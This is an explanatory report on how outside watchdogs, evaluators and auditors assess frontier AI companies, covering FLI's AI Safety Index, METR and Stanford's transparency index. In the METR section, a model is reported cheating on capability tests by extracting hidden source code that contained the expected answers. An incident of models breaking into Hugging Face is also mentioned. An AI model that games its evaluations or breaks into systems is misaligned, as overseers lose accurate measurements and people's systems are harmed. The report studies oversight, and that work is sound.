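# Independent watchdogs and standard-setters for AI safety: how they assess AI companies and what makes their assessments credible

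## What AI safety watchdogs do and who uses their work

AI safety watchdogs are outside groups, most of them nonprofits, that assess the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models and publish what they find. These developers, known as frontier AI companies, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The watchdogs usually work without the companies' permission and have no legal power over them. Other organisations test models, audit companies and write safety standards. Most of this work is driven by the fear that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or could escape its developer's control.

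Frontier AI companies do most of the safety testing of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, describes a typical procedure in which internal teams first assess what a model can do, then whether its safeguards are good enough. Outsiders may "complement and support" both stages. The public learns about this work mainly from safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A system card is the company's report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks, published with the model.

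### Why outsiders want a check

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) discusses how a company can misjudge its own safety because it lacks knowledge or because it has an interest in the result. Close-knit teams tend to dismiss their own doubts, and no developer can foresee everything people will do with its model. The company that decides whether a model is safe to release also profits from releasing it soon, so safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off on it early. Readers of the system card often cannot tell under what conditions a test ran, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

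The frameworks also have gaps. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the reviewers note that five companies had published fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. Without a stated threshold, outsiders cannot show that a company has crossed one.

Watchdogs can do some of this work using only public documents. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written about chemical and biological tests of their spring 2025 models with STREAM, a standard for reporting such tests. Anyone can do this kind of review without asking permission. It shows which kinds of information a company left out of its account of a test, but not the information itself.

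There is some evidence that outside testing catches real problems. Brundage and colleagues cite testing in which two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety issues that developers then dealt with before release.

### Four roles

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit watchdog whose index gives AI companies letter grades. It doesn't need a contract with the companies to grade them, so it has no duty to keep its findings confidential, but it depends heavily on what they choose to disclose.

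METR, a nonprofit research group, is a third-party evaluator, which is an outside organisation that tests a company's models or reviews its safety work, often with access the company grants. Access means whatever an assessor may see or use, from the public product to internal models, documents and staff. METR signs confidentiality agreements in exchange for seeing things that a watchdog cannot.

An auditor uses non-public information to check a company's claims and practices against a stated standard. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, says he has audited around 30 AI companies (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, *Scientific American*, September 2026). At the frontier companies, auditing is still only partly developed. Brundage and colleagues note that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public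 products, and they propose levels of assurance so that readers know how far to trust a given audit.

Lastly, a standards body writes the standards that the other watchdogs check companies against. A standard is a written statement of what a company must do, precise enough for an outsider to tell whether the company did it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit where Brundage works, designs standards for audits.

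Testing a model is different from auditing a company, though people often confuse these roles. For example, CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators who "audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them". A model can pass every test while the company guards it badly or uses it internally in ways that no outside tester saw. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole organisation, including its security and how it makes safety decisions.

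### The steps of an assessment

An assessor chooses a standard, gathers evidence, judges it and publishes the findings. The company under review can influence all four steps. METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful example because METR was unusually open about its terms.

METR used its own measure, the time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours a human would need, at which a model should succeed half the time. But METR also had to say whether the model had reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, a threshold from OpenAI's own safety framework. OpenAI also influences how evaluators set up their tests. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the company says it gives evaluators guidance on drawing out a model's best performance and asks them to run at least one baseline through Codex, its coding agent. This makes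 technical sense because the "harness", the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and retries, can change the score a great deal, and a poor one makes a model look less capable than it is. Such guidance should raise the measured danger, which a company wouldn't want if it only cared about looking safe, but it still gives OpenAI a role in designing the tests of its own models.

OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw chain of thought (the text it produces while reasoning) and answers to a questionnaire about risk. Many evaluators get less. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026), testers said they sometimes had days with a model where they once had weeks. They said they often shared a single connection with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits.

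Chiodo told Krywko that auditors mainly need to talk to staff, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced that November gave "embedded assessors" from four outside organisations narrower access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One of the four, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships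 to deepen.

Judging was the hardest step in the GPT-5.6 Sol case. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was below the Critical level based on the long-run trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. That conclusion may well be right, but OpenAI supplied those benchmark scores.

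Social ties can also sway auditors' judgment. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The field is small enough that ties can form even when auditors and employees don't work side by side. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended.

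Before METR could publish its post, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. METR says both sides understood this as a check for confidential material, and that the review did not lead it to change any conclusions. It also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and that the public should therefore not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) support METR's account. Assessors must get written approval before they publish, and their findings count as confidential if they come from an unreleased model. One excerpt exempts results from publicly available versions, so OpenAI has the most control before a model's release, when a warning would matter most.

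Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed somewhat looser terms in September 2026. Embedded evaluators could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards expects the line between permitted and prohibited removals to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

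How companies respond after publication is harder to trace. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, reviewed 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of those findings, it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and credited to the finding. The 154 would include problems that companies fixed without saying so, so the figure overstates how much companies ignore. But it does show that outsiders can rarely confirm that a finding changed anything.

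### Investors, policymakers and journalists

Investors and insurers want risks they can price. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), insurers have no trusted third-party basis for evaluating catastrophic AI risks. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether, and they also see a danger of adverse selection. As long as buyers cannot check safety claims, a careless company can make the same claims as a careful one and spend less. Investors and insurers need a verdict on each company as a whole, in a form that is the same for every company. An underwriter can do little with an estimate that ranges from 11 to 270 hours depending on how the evaluator treats cheating.

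Policymakers need a test they can write into law, one that an auditor can apply and a court can enforce. The easiest test is whether companies keep their own published promises, as a 2026 Illinois law requires. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would go further and have auditors judge whether the largest developers' practices are good enough. Auditors would need an agreed definition of "good enough", but Krywko reports that no standard yet exists even for what a rigorous audit involves. Of the 211 evaluators' findings that Casper and colleagues could track, 40 drew a documented response from policymakers, and only one of those responses involved binding action.

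Journalists look for a comparison to report, such as a ranking of companies or a promise set against what followed, as in NPR's story on the embedded assessors. A fair ranking puts every company through the same test, but the fairest test for a ranking may be a poor guide to the worst a model can do. OpenAI's playbook separates the two aims. It calls for holding the tasks, scoring and budget fixed to compare models, and for using the strongest setup a capable user would plausibly build to find out how dangerous one model could be. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in one cybersecurity test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), performance rose by up to 59% and was still climbing. A score taken at the smaller budget might be good enough for a ranking, but it would badly mislead a legislator about what the model can do.

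### Consent and staff

Nearly all testing inside the companies depends on their consent. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. Chan said this dependence was why testing windows were short and access was limited. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' new openness was good but depended entirely on their goodwill.

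Laws could make audits mandatory, but they would not supply qualified auditors. Irwin (2026) found too few people with the right skills to staff the audit regimes that legislators are now drafting (*Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*). Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, since auditors cannot check work that none of them knows how to do.

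### Five questions to ask of any assessment

1. What was the standard? A reader should be able to find the text, see who wrote it, and see whether it existed before the assessor looked at the evidence.

2. What access did the assessor have? Public documents, a rate-limited connection to a model and interviews with staff support very different conclusions, even when the reports sound equally sure of themselves.

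3. Who paid? OpenAI offers payment to all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, and says that no payment depends on the result. Some assessors decline it. METR says it takes no money from frontier AI companies. Philanthropists have filled part of the gap, but a proposal in Tech Policy Press calls their support unpredictable and suggests that the companies pay into a common fund instead.

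4. Who could block or edit publication? The contract matters more here than the company's habits. A right of veto that a company has never used can still make an assessor cautious.

5. Can others repeat the judgment? The scoring sheet in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* is a good model. For each indicator, meaning each item on which an index scores a company, the sheet gives the question, the company's own words and the score. On how OpenAI acquires its training data, the score is 0, and a reader can look at the quoted passage and disagree. Tests of models are harder to repeat, since the tasks may be secret and the model may change. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government asks evaluators to disclose enough for others to replicate the work where feasible, and to make openness the default. Reporting habits still vary, and *Audit Cards* (2025)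 names the lack of reporting standards as one barrier to meaningful transparency.

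## The AI Safety Index: letter grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024. The latest, from July 2026, grades nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. None scored above a C+.

### How FLI arrives at a grade

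FLI chooses companies mainly by their models' rank on Arena, a public leaderboard, and by whether they are still investing in more powerful models. It also wants at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when FLI made its choice, but FLI kept it for one more edition.

FLI's staff then gather evidence on 37 indicators, which they sort into six domains:

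- Risk assessment (6 indicators): the tests for dangerous capabilities that a company has actually run on its flagship model, and whether outsiders checked them.
- Current harms (9): scores on safety benchmarks, privacy and watermarking, plus two indicators new in 2026, on major safety incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4): the quality of the company's published framework, on indicators that FLI took from the nonprofit SaferAI.
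- Existential safety (4): whether the company has a credible plan for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10): a wide range of things, from publishing the instructions that steer a model to taking positions on safety laws.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own documents, news reports and benchmark results from other research groups. In April 2026 FLI also sent each company a 35-question survey about matters companies rarely disclose, such as how they investigate whistleblowers' reports and whether outside testers have financial ties to the company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it.

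On June 3 FLI gave all its evidence to a panel of seven reviewers, including Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Reviewers graded only the domains they knew about. Each reviewer read the evidence for a whole domain, weighted the indicators as they saw fit and gave each company a single letter grade for that domain, rather than scoring each indicator.

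FLI gave them a short description of what each letter means. For safety frameworks, an A requires clear thresholds and strong accountability, a C means the company has a basic framework that lacks clear thresholds or detail about governance, and an F means it has no credible framework. FLI intends these as absolute standards, so in principle every company could get an A.

FLI converts the letters into numbers on the US college scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts 0.3. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it has. If reviewers weighted indicators equally within each domain, one indicator in existential safety would count two and a half times as much as one in information sharing.

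### The July 2026 grades

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
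| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Even the leaders did poorly on existential safety. According to the Future of Life Institute, the top three beat the rest in this category because of their research record and support for outside researchers, not because any had an explicit strategy. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

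In risk assessment, the reviewers found that no company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. These trials measure how much a model helps people do something harmful. Almost none had an independent review of its safety tests. xAI failed on current harms after reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of children and "nudify" photographs of real people.

### What the averaging does

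A reader who averages Anthropic's six letters does not get the published score:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

FLI published 2.66 for Anthropic. The gap runs in the same direction for all nine companies, ranging from 0.06 for Google DeepMind to 0.31 for Z.ai. FLI probably rounds each score down to the letter below instead of to the nearest one. The overall grades fit this explanation. Anthropic's 2.66 is 0.04 short of a B- but counts as a C+, and xAI's 0.65 is 0.05 short of a D- but counts as an F. If FLI also rounds down the domain averages, the domain letters will nearly always be slightly lower than the averages they represent.

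The existential safety domain lowers the leading companies' averages. Without it, Anthropic's letters average 2.80, which is a B-. FLI included the domain deliberately, saying that the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address existential risk strategy and that planning for such risks has become urgent. Someone who cares mainly about privacy or deepfakes might leave the domain out and conclude that Anthropic is doing fairly well. But the companies rank in the same order by average letter with or without existential safety.

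OpenAI's grade shows how little a change of letter can mean. In the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31 and got a C+. In July 2026 it scored 2.28 and got a C. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as far, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its letter stayed the same. If three reviewers graded a domain, changing one reviewer's grade for OpenAI from a C+ to a B- would have raised its domain average by 0.13 and its overall score by 0.02, about what it needed for a C+. The 2026 report lists OpenAI as a C in its table and a C+ in the text beneath, apparently because the score was so close to the borderline.

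Between the two editions, two of the eight winter reviewers also left, Trager joined, and FLI added the indicators on incidents and military use. Any of these changes could easily account for a difference of 0.03. The larger gaps are more trustworthy. Google DeepMind, in third place, is 0.69 points ahead of Meta, in fourth, and no plausible change of reviewers would close that gap.

### Weaker pledges to pause

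The most important finding in the 2026 edition is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to stop developing or releasing a model under certain conditions. The Future of Life Institute found this by comparing the wording of the companies' earlier safety frameworks with that of the new ones.

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause whenever its ability to build more powerful models outstripped its ability to follow its own safety procedures. In February 2026 it gave up that unilateral promise. It now commits to delay as needed only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors.

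Google DeepMind weakened its commitment to pause across three versions of its framework. In the first, the company said "we would put on hold further deployment or development" if safeguards were not ready. In the second, it said its response "may involve" a hold. The third version has no such commitment.

OpenAI once said that it would release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI still promises to halt development of a model at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

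Meta's old framework had a "Stop" trigger for models at its highest risk level. In April 2026, Meta replaced that trigger with "Develop with Mitigations". At the next level down, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations".

Anyone can check this finding by comparing the versions, without having to trust the panel's judgment. But some of the commentary goes further than the documents. On the website of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Russell says that companies are now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". OpenAI's framework allows loosening only if the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's. Those conditions may prove weak, since OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them, but they don't amount to a plan to release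 unsafe systems.

The panel also took a side in a dispute over whether a company should pause when its competitors don't. Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, so a company that holds back alone could make things worse. The reviewers reply that if every company's promise depends on its competitors, each can wait for the others and nobody stops. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. The panel considers this insufficient and wants each company to treat its promise to pause as binding whatever its competitors do. A reader who finds Anthropic's argument convincing will think that its framework lost less than the panel says.

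The grades for safety frameworks barely reflect any of this. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic rose from a C+ to a B- and Meta from a D+ to a C-. OpenAI's grade didn't change, and only Google DeepMind's fell. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel also gave Anthropic credit for having the most detailed framework and for promising outside reviews. Both judgments can be right, but an average grade doesn't show both, so someone who looked only at the letters would conclude that Anthropic and Meta had improved.

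### Four editions

The first edition graded six companies. The table shows the three since then.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
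| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

The top three companies have kept their order throughout. Anthropic's score moved by only 0.03 in a year, although the company changed considerably. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised Anthropic for running the only trials of biological risk with human participants and for not training its models on users' data. By December, it had run no such trial in its latest round of testing and had started to train on users' conversations by default. FLI noted both changes as deteriorations, but Anthropic's overall score still rose slightly, and its grade for risk assessment, the domain that covers such trials, rose from a C+ to a B.

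DeepSeek's scores are harder to explain. It had no published safety framework in any of the three editions, yet its grade rose from an F to a D and fell back to an F. One possible reason is that the reviewers in December 2025 gave Chinese companies credit for practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content. A company's score can evidently move by half a point or more without much change in how it behaves.

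In 2026, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta had skipped the winter survey and answered the next one, while xAI did the reverse. Their new ranks may also reflect Meta's much fuller framework, published in April 2026, and xAI's Grok scandal. But a company that doesn't answer gives the reviewers less evidence, and xAI's steepest falls were in governance and information sharing, where much of it comes from the survey.

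### Whether companies changed anything

Whistleblowing policies are the best test of the index's influence, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) made a specific request and then kept checking whether companies met it. In July 2025 only OpenAI had published its policy, which it did after journalists exposed its restrictive non-disparagement clauses. FLI urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish theirs. Anthropic had promised to do so by December and had done it by the following summer. Google DeepMind and Meta described their policies in the survey but didn't publish them in full, and xAI published nothing.

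That is one company out of four, and Anthropic had other reasons to act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to give staff an anonymous channel for reporting safety concerns and protects those who use it. Anthropic didn't mention the index when it described its new policy to FLI, but said the policy was in line with the latest version of its safety framework. FLI may well have contributed to the change, but the timing alone can't show that.

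Safety frameworks are a similar case. FLI told xAI in July 2025 to strengthen its draft framework, and xAI published a final version the next month. But xAI had already promised a framework when it signed voluntary commitments drawn up at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Z.ai signed the same commitments and still hasn't published a framework, although FLI has asked it for one in three editions in a row.

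The clearest effect of the index is that more companies now answer the Future of Life Institute's questions. The winter edition listed completing the survey among the "progress highlights" of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This has some value because the answers are public and a few contain facts that no company had put in a system card, but completing a survey is still far from making a model safer.

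### What the news made of the grades

FLI lists The New York Times, the Financial Times, Reuters and Nature among the outlets that covered the winter 2025 edition of the index. Reporters drew quite different stories from the July 2026 edition.

AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) described the index as a ranking and reported both Anthropic's first place and the industry's failure on "existential" threats. This is a fair summary of the table because it gives the companies' order and shows that their safety standards are low in absolute terms.

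NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) led with the pledges instead, and said the leading companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. "Quietly" is debatable, since the companies made these changes in published documents and Anthropic explained its reasons. NPR also called the index a "third-party review", which listeners could take to mean that someone had examined the companies from the inside, when FLI had only public evidence and the survey.

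The boldest reading of the index came from Krishan (2026), in the newsletter article *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. Krishan called Anthropic the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts, and contrasted this with reports linking its technology to a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 people. The panel had ranked Anthropic first, but with only a C+, and had judged even the strongest companies far from adequate. Readers can easily mistake first place in such a ranking for a finding that the company is the safest.

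Krishan's contrast does point to a weakness in the method. Military use is one of nine indicators in one of six domains. The reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", but its grade for current harms still rose from a C+ to a B-. Because the grades are averages, a company can make up for one very serious matter with good marks on benchmarks and privacy. Some readers will think certain conduct should cap a company's grade whatever else it does, but FLI's method has no such rule.

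### Objections and FLI's replies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) cannot check what companies tell it, so it must assume that their official reports are truthful. It calls this a significant limitation given the stakes. It also often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. FLI therefore chooses indicators for which public evidence exists. This keeps the comparison workable but leaves out some of the most important questions, such as how well a company protects its models from theft.

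This also gives companies an incentive to disclose less. In the 2026 survey, OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. No other company said how its outside testing related to its internal use. FLI then advised OpenAI to assess risks before broad internal use, but gave no matching advice to the companies that had said nothing. OpenAI's grades may not have suffered, since it still leads in risk assessment, but a cautious lawyer at another company could conclude that it is safest not to answer such questions.

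Another complaint is that FLI keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential. This is defensible, since a professor who hopes to work with a company's researchers may grade more honestly in private. But outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers all gave a company a C or half gave it a B and half a D. Rating agencies that score ordinary corporations on social and environmental conduct often disagree widely, so there is no reason to assume FLI's reviewers agree. According to FLI's summary, they split over governance at the weaker companies, where some saw nothing to evaluate and others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation against whistleblowers. FLI could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming reviewers.

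Readers also can't see how much any one fact affected a grade. The index publishes all the evidence with links, which is more than many ratings offer, but it doesn't score each indicator as Stanford's transparency index does. A company that wants to know why it got a D can rely only on the reviewers' published comments.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is itself an advocacy group, funded by donations, and its home page lists the index alongside campaigns such as "Protect What's Human" and the "Pro-Human AI Declaration". FLI says that independent experts do all the scoring and that it picked them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, though it concedes that their backgrounds shape their judgments. But FLI selects the experts, chooses the indicators and compiles the evidence, and one of the reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

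The grading scale favors a political position. A company can earn an A for information sharing only if it "publicly and legislatively advocates for stronger safety and accountability standards". Google DeepMind opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, arguing that it would burden developers and stifle innovation. Even someone who thinks the company was wrong could doubt that its grade for sharing information should depend on that position. This objection doesn't apply to most of the index, though, because whether a company has published a framework or run an uplift trial is a factual question that doesn't depend on FLI's politics.

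Two of the ten information-sharing indicators look worse, because they reward companies for cooperating with FLI and supporting its campaign. One gives credit for answering FLI's survey, and the other for endorsing an October 2025 open letter that FLI organised. The letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The description given to the reviewers does not mention that FLI organised the letter.

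In practice, these two indicators have little effect on the scores. If a reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally, the two together would make up a thirtieth of the total, so getting an A rather than an F on both would raise a company's overall score by about 0.13 points. Z.ai answered the survey, and its chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only company leader to sign the letter. It still got a D for information sharing, well below the three leading American companies, where some employees signed but nobody in charge did. The two indicators might be enough to explain why Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did neither. FLI would lose almost nothing by dropping both, and doing so would remove an easy target for critics.

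## Checklists and product tests: Stanford, SaferAI and FAR.AI

The Future of Life Institute's letter grades don't show how much any single fact counted. Other assessors make smaller judgments that readers can dispute separately, though someone still has to decide which ones to count. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities award points for individual disclosures. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores safety frameworks against a long list of criteria. FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, attacks the models themselves and estimates what a successful attack costs.

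### A hundred questions about disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI developers tell the public about their flagship foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can build products on. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point with no partial credit. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, labour and computing power. Thirty cover the model itself, including its risks and how the company released it, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as usage policies and incident reports.

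Each indicator has a definition, notes on what earns the point and an example of a good enough answer. One covers the cost of building the model. Only IBM and Writer, a startup that sells AI to businesses, gave a figure. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 model at about $10 million.

Two team members scored each company separately on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgments and settled the other 138 by discussion. This agreement is good evidence that different people interpret the checklist in the same way, though it can't show that the checklist includes the right indicators.

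Each company then received its draft scores and had a week to begin its response. Many exchanged long emails with the team or met with it online. On average they clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. These are large changes, given that only 11 points separate Anthropic from OpenAI in the final scores. The gains are mostly legitimate, since a company that clarifies its answer has disclosed more, but they also mean that the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into it.

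Seven companies wrote their own reports, and Wan and colleagues compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, from public sources. The compiled reports scored about half as high as the companies' own. To check whether the six companies were less open, the researchers looked at six indicators that depend on public facts, such as whether a company has released its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 on these indicators, and the others averaged 3.5. The companies that didn't write reports are therefore probably less open, but by less than their total scores suggest.

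### Why the three averages don't make a trend

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Some of the fall in 2025 may come from changes to the indicators rather than companies disclosing less. Only nine indicators stayed the same that year. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and reworked the other 36, often to make them stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do. It must now list the capabilities it specifically optimised for in the later stages of training, so a company that published the same information in both years could lose the point.

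The evidence changed too. In 2023 the researchers used only public information. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which companies used to reveal new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 only some companies submitted reports. The list of companies also changed each year, with Chinese developers joining in 2025.

Following the same companies across the editions removes the last of these problems. Five large developers appear in all three.

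| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

Their averages are 38, 49.6 and 38.4, so they ended about where they began, though on a harder test. AI21 Labs is the only other company with a score in every edition. With it included, the average rises from about 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025, so whether scores appear to have improved depends on whether one small company is counted.

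Individual answers are better evidence of a decline than the averages. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power, and in 2025 it named no provider. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, although it had published one for Llama 2. Some companies clearly disclose less than they did, but we can't work out how much less from the averages. IBM still improved under the stricter questions, rising from 64 to 95.

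### Why the largest companies sit in the middle

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. The five companies in the table above, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46.

Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies share an incentive to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one. They know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures. They also point out that the top three companies sell mainly to other businesses. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and testing, which most chatbot users don't do.

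This is plausible, but the companies with the most advanced models may also have more to gain from secrecy. Google told the researchers that exact figures on computing power could help competitors work out its approach. Anthropic gave the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 of the 100 indicators. Copyright lawsuits give every developer a reason to keep quiet about training data. The scores fit all these explanations about equally well.

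The index seems to have changed what companies publish. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models' weights from theft. An earlier study of companies' voluntary commitments found that 11 of 16 published nothing on this, and Wan and colleagues say the index prompted some of the new disclosures. No one has traced as direct an effect to the AI Safety Index's letter grades. But the number of companies willing to write a report fell from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025, out of 23 that the researchers contacted, and one company replied that its team was too busy.

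The researchers disclose their industry ties. Percy Liang, a senior author, co-founded the AI company Together AI. Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the scores were final, and a colleague reviewed his work.

A high score doesn't show that a company's models are safe. A company earns the point for risk thresholds by publishing them, however high it sets them. IBM's score shows that a developer can answer nearly all of the questions if it wants to, which weakens the excuse that the questions are unreasonable, but the score is weak evidence about whether IBM's models are safer than OpenAI's.

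### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI studies what companies promise. In Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, its researchers scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four parts:

- Risk identification: how the company finds dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet, and works out how they could lead to harm.
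- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the company will accept, and what measurements would show that it has reached that limit.
- Risk treatment: the safeguards, the security measures and the checks on whether they work.
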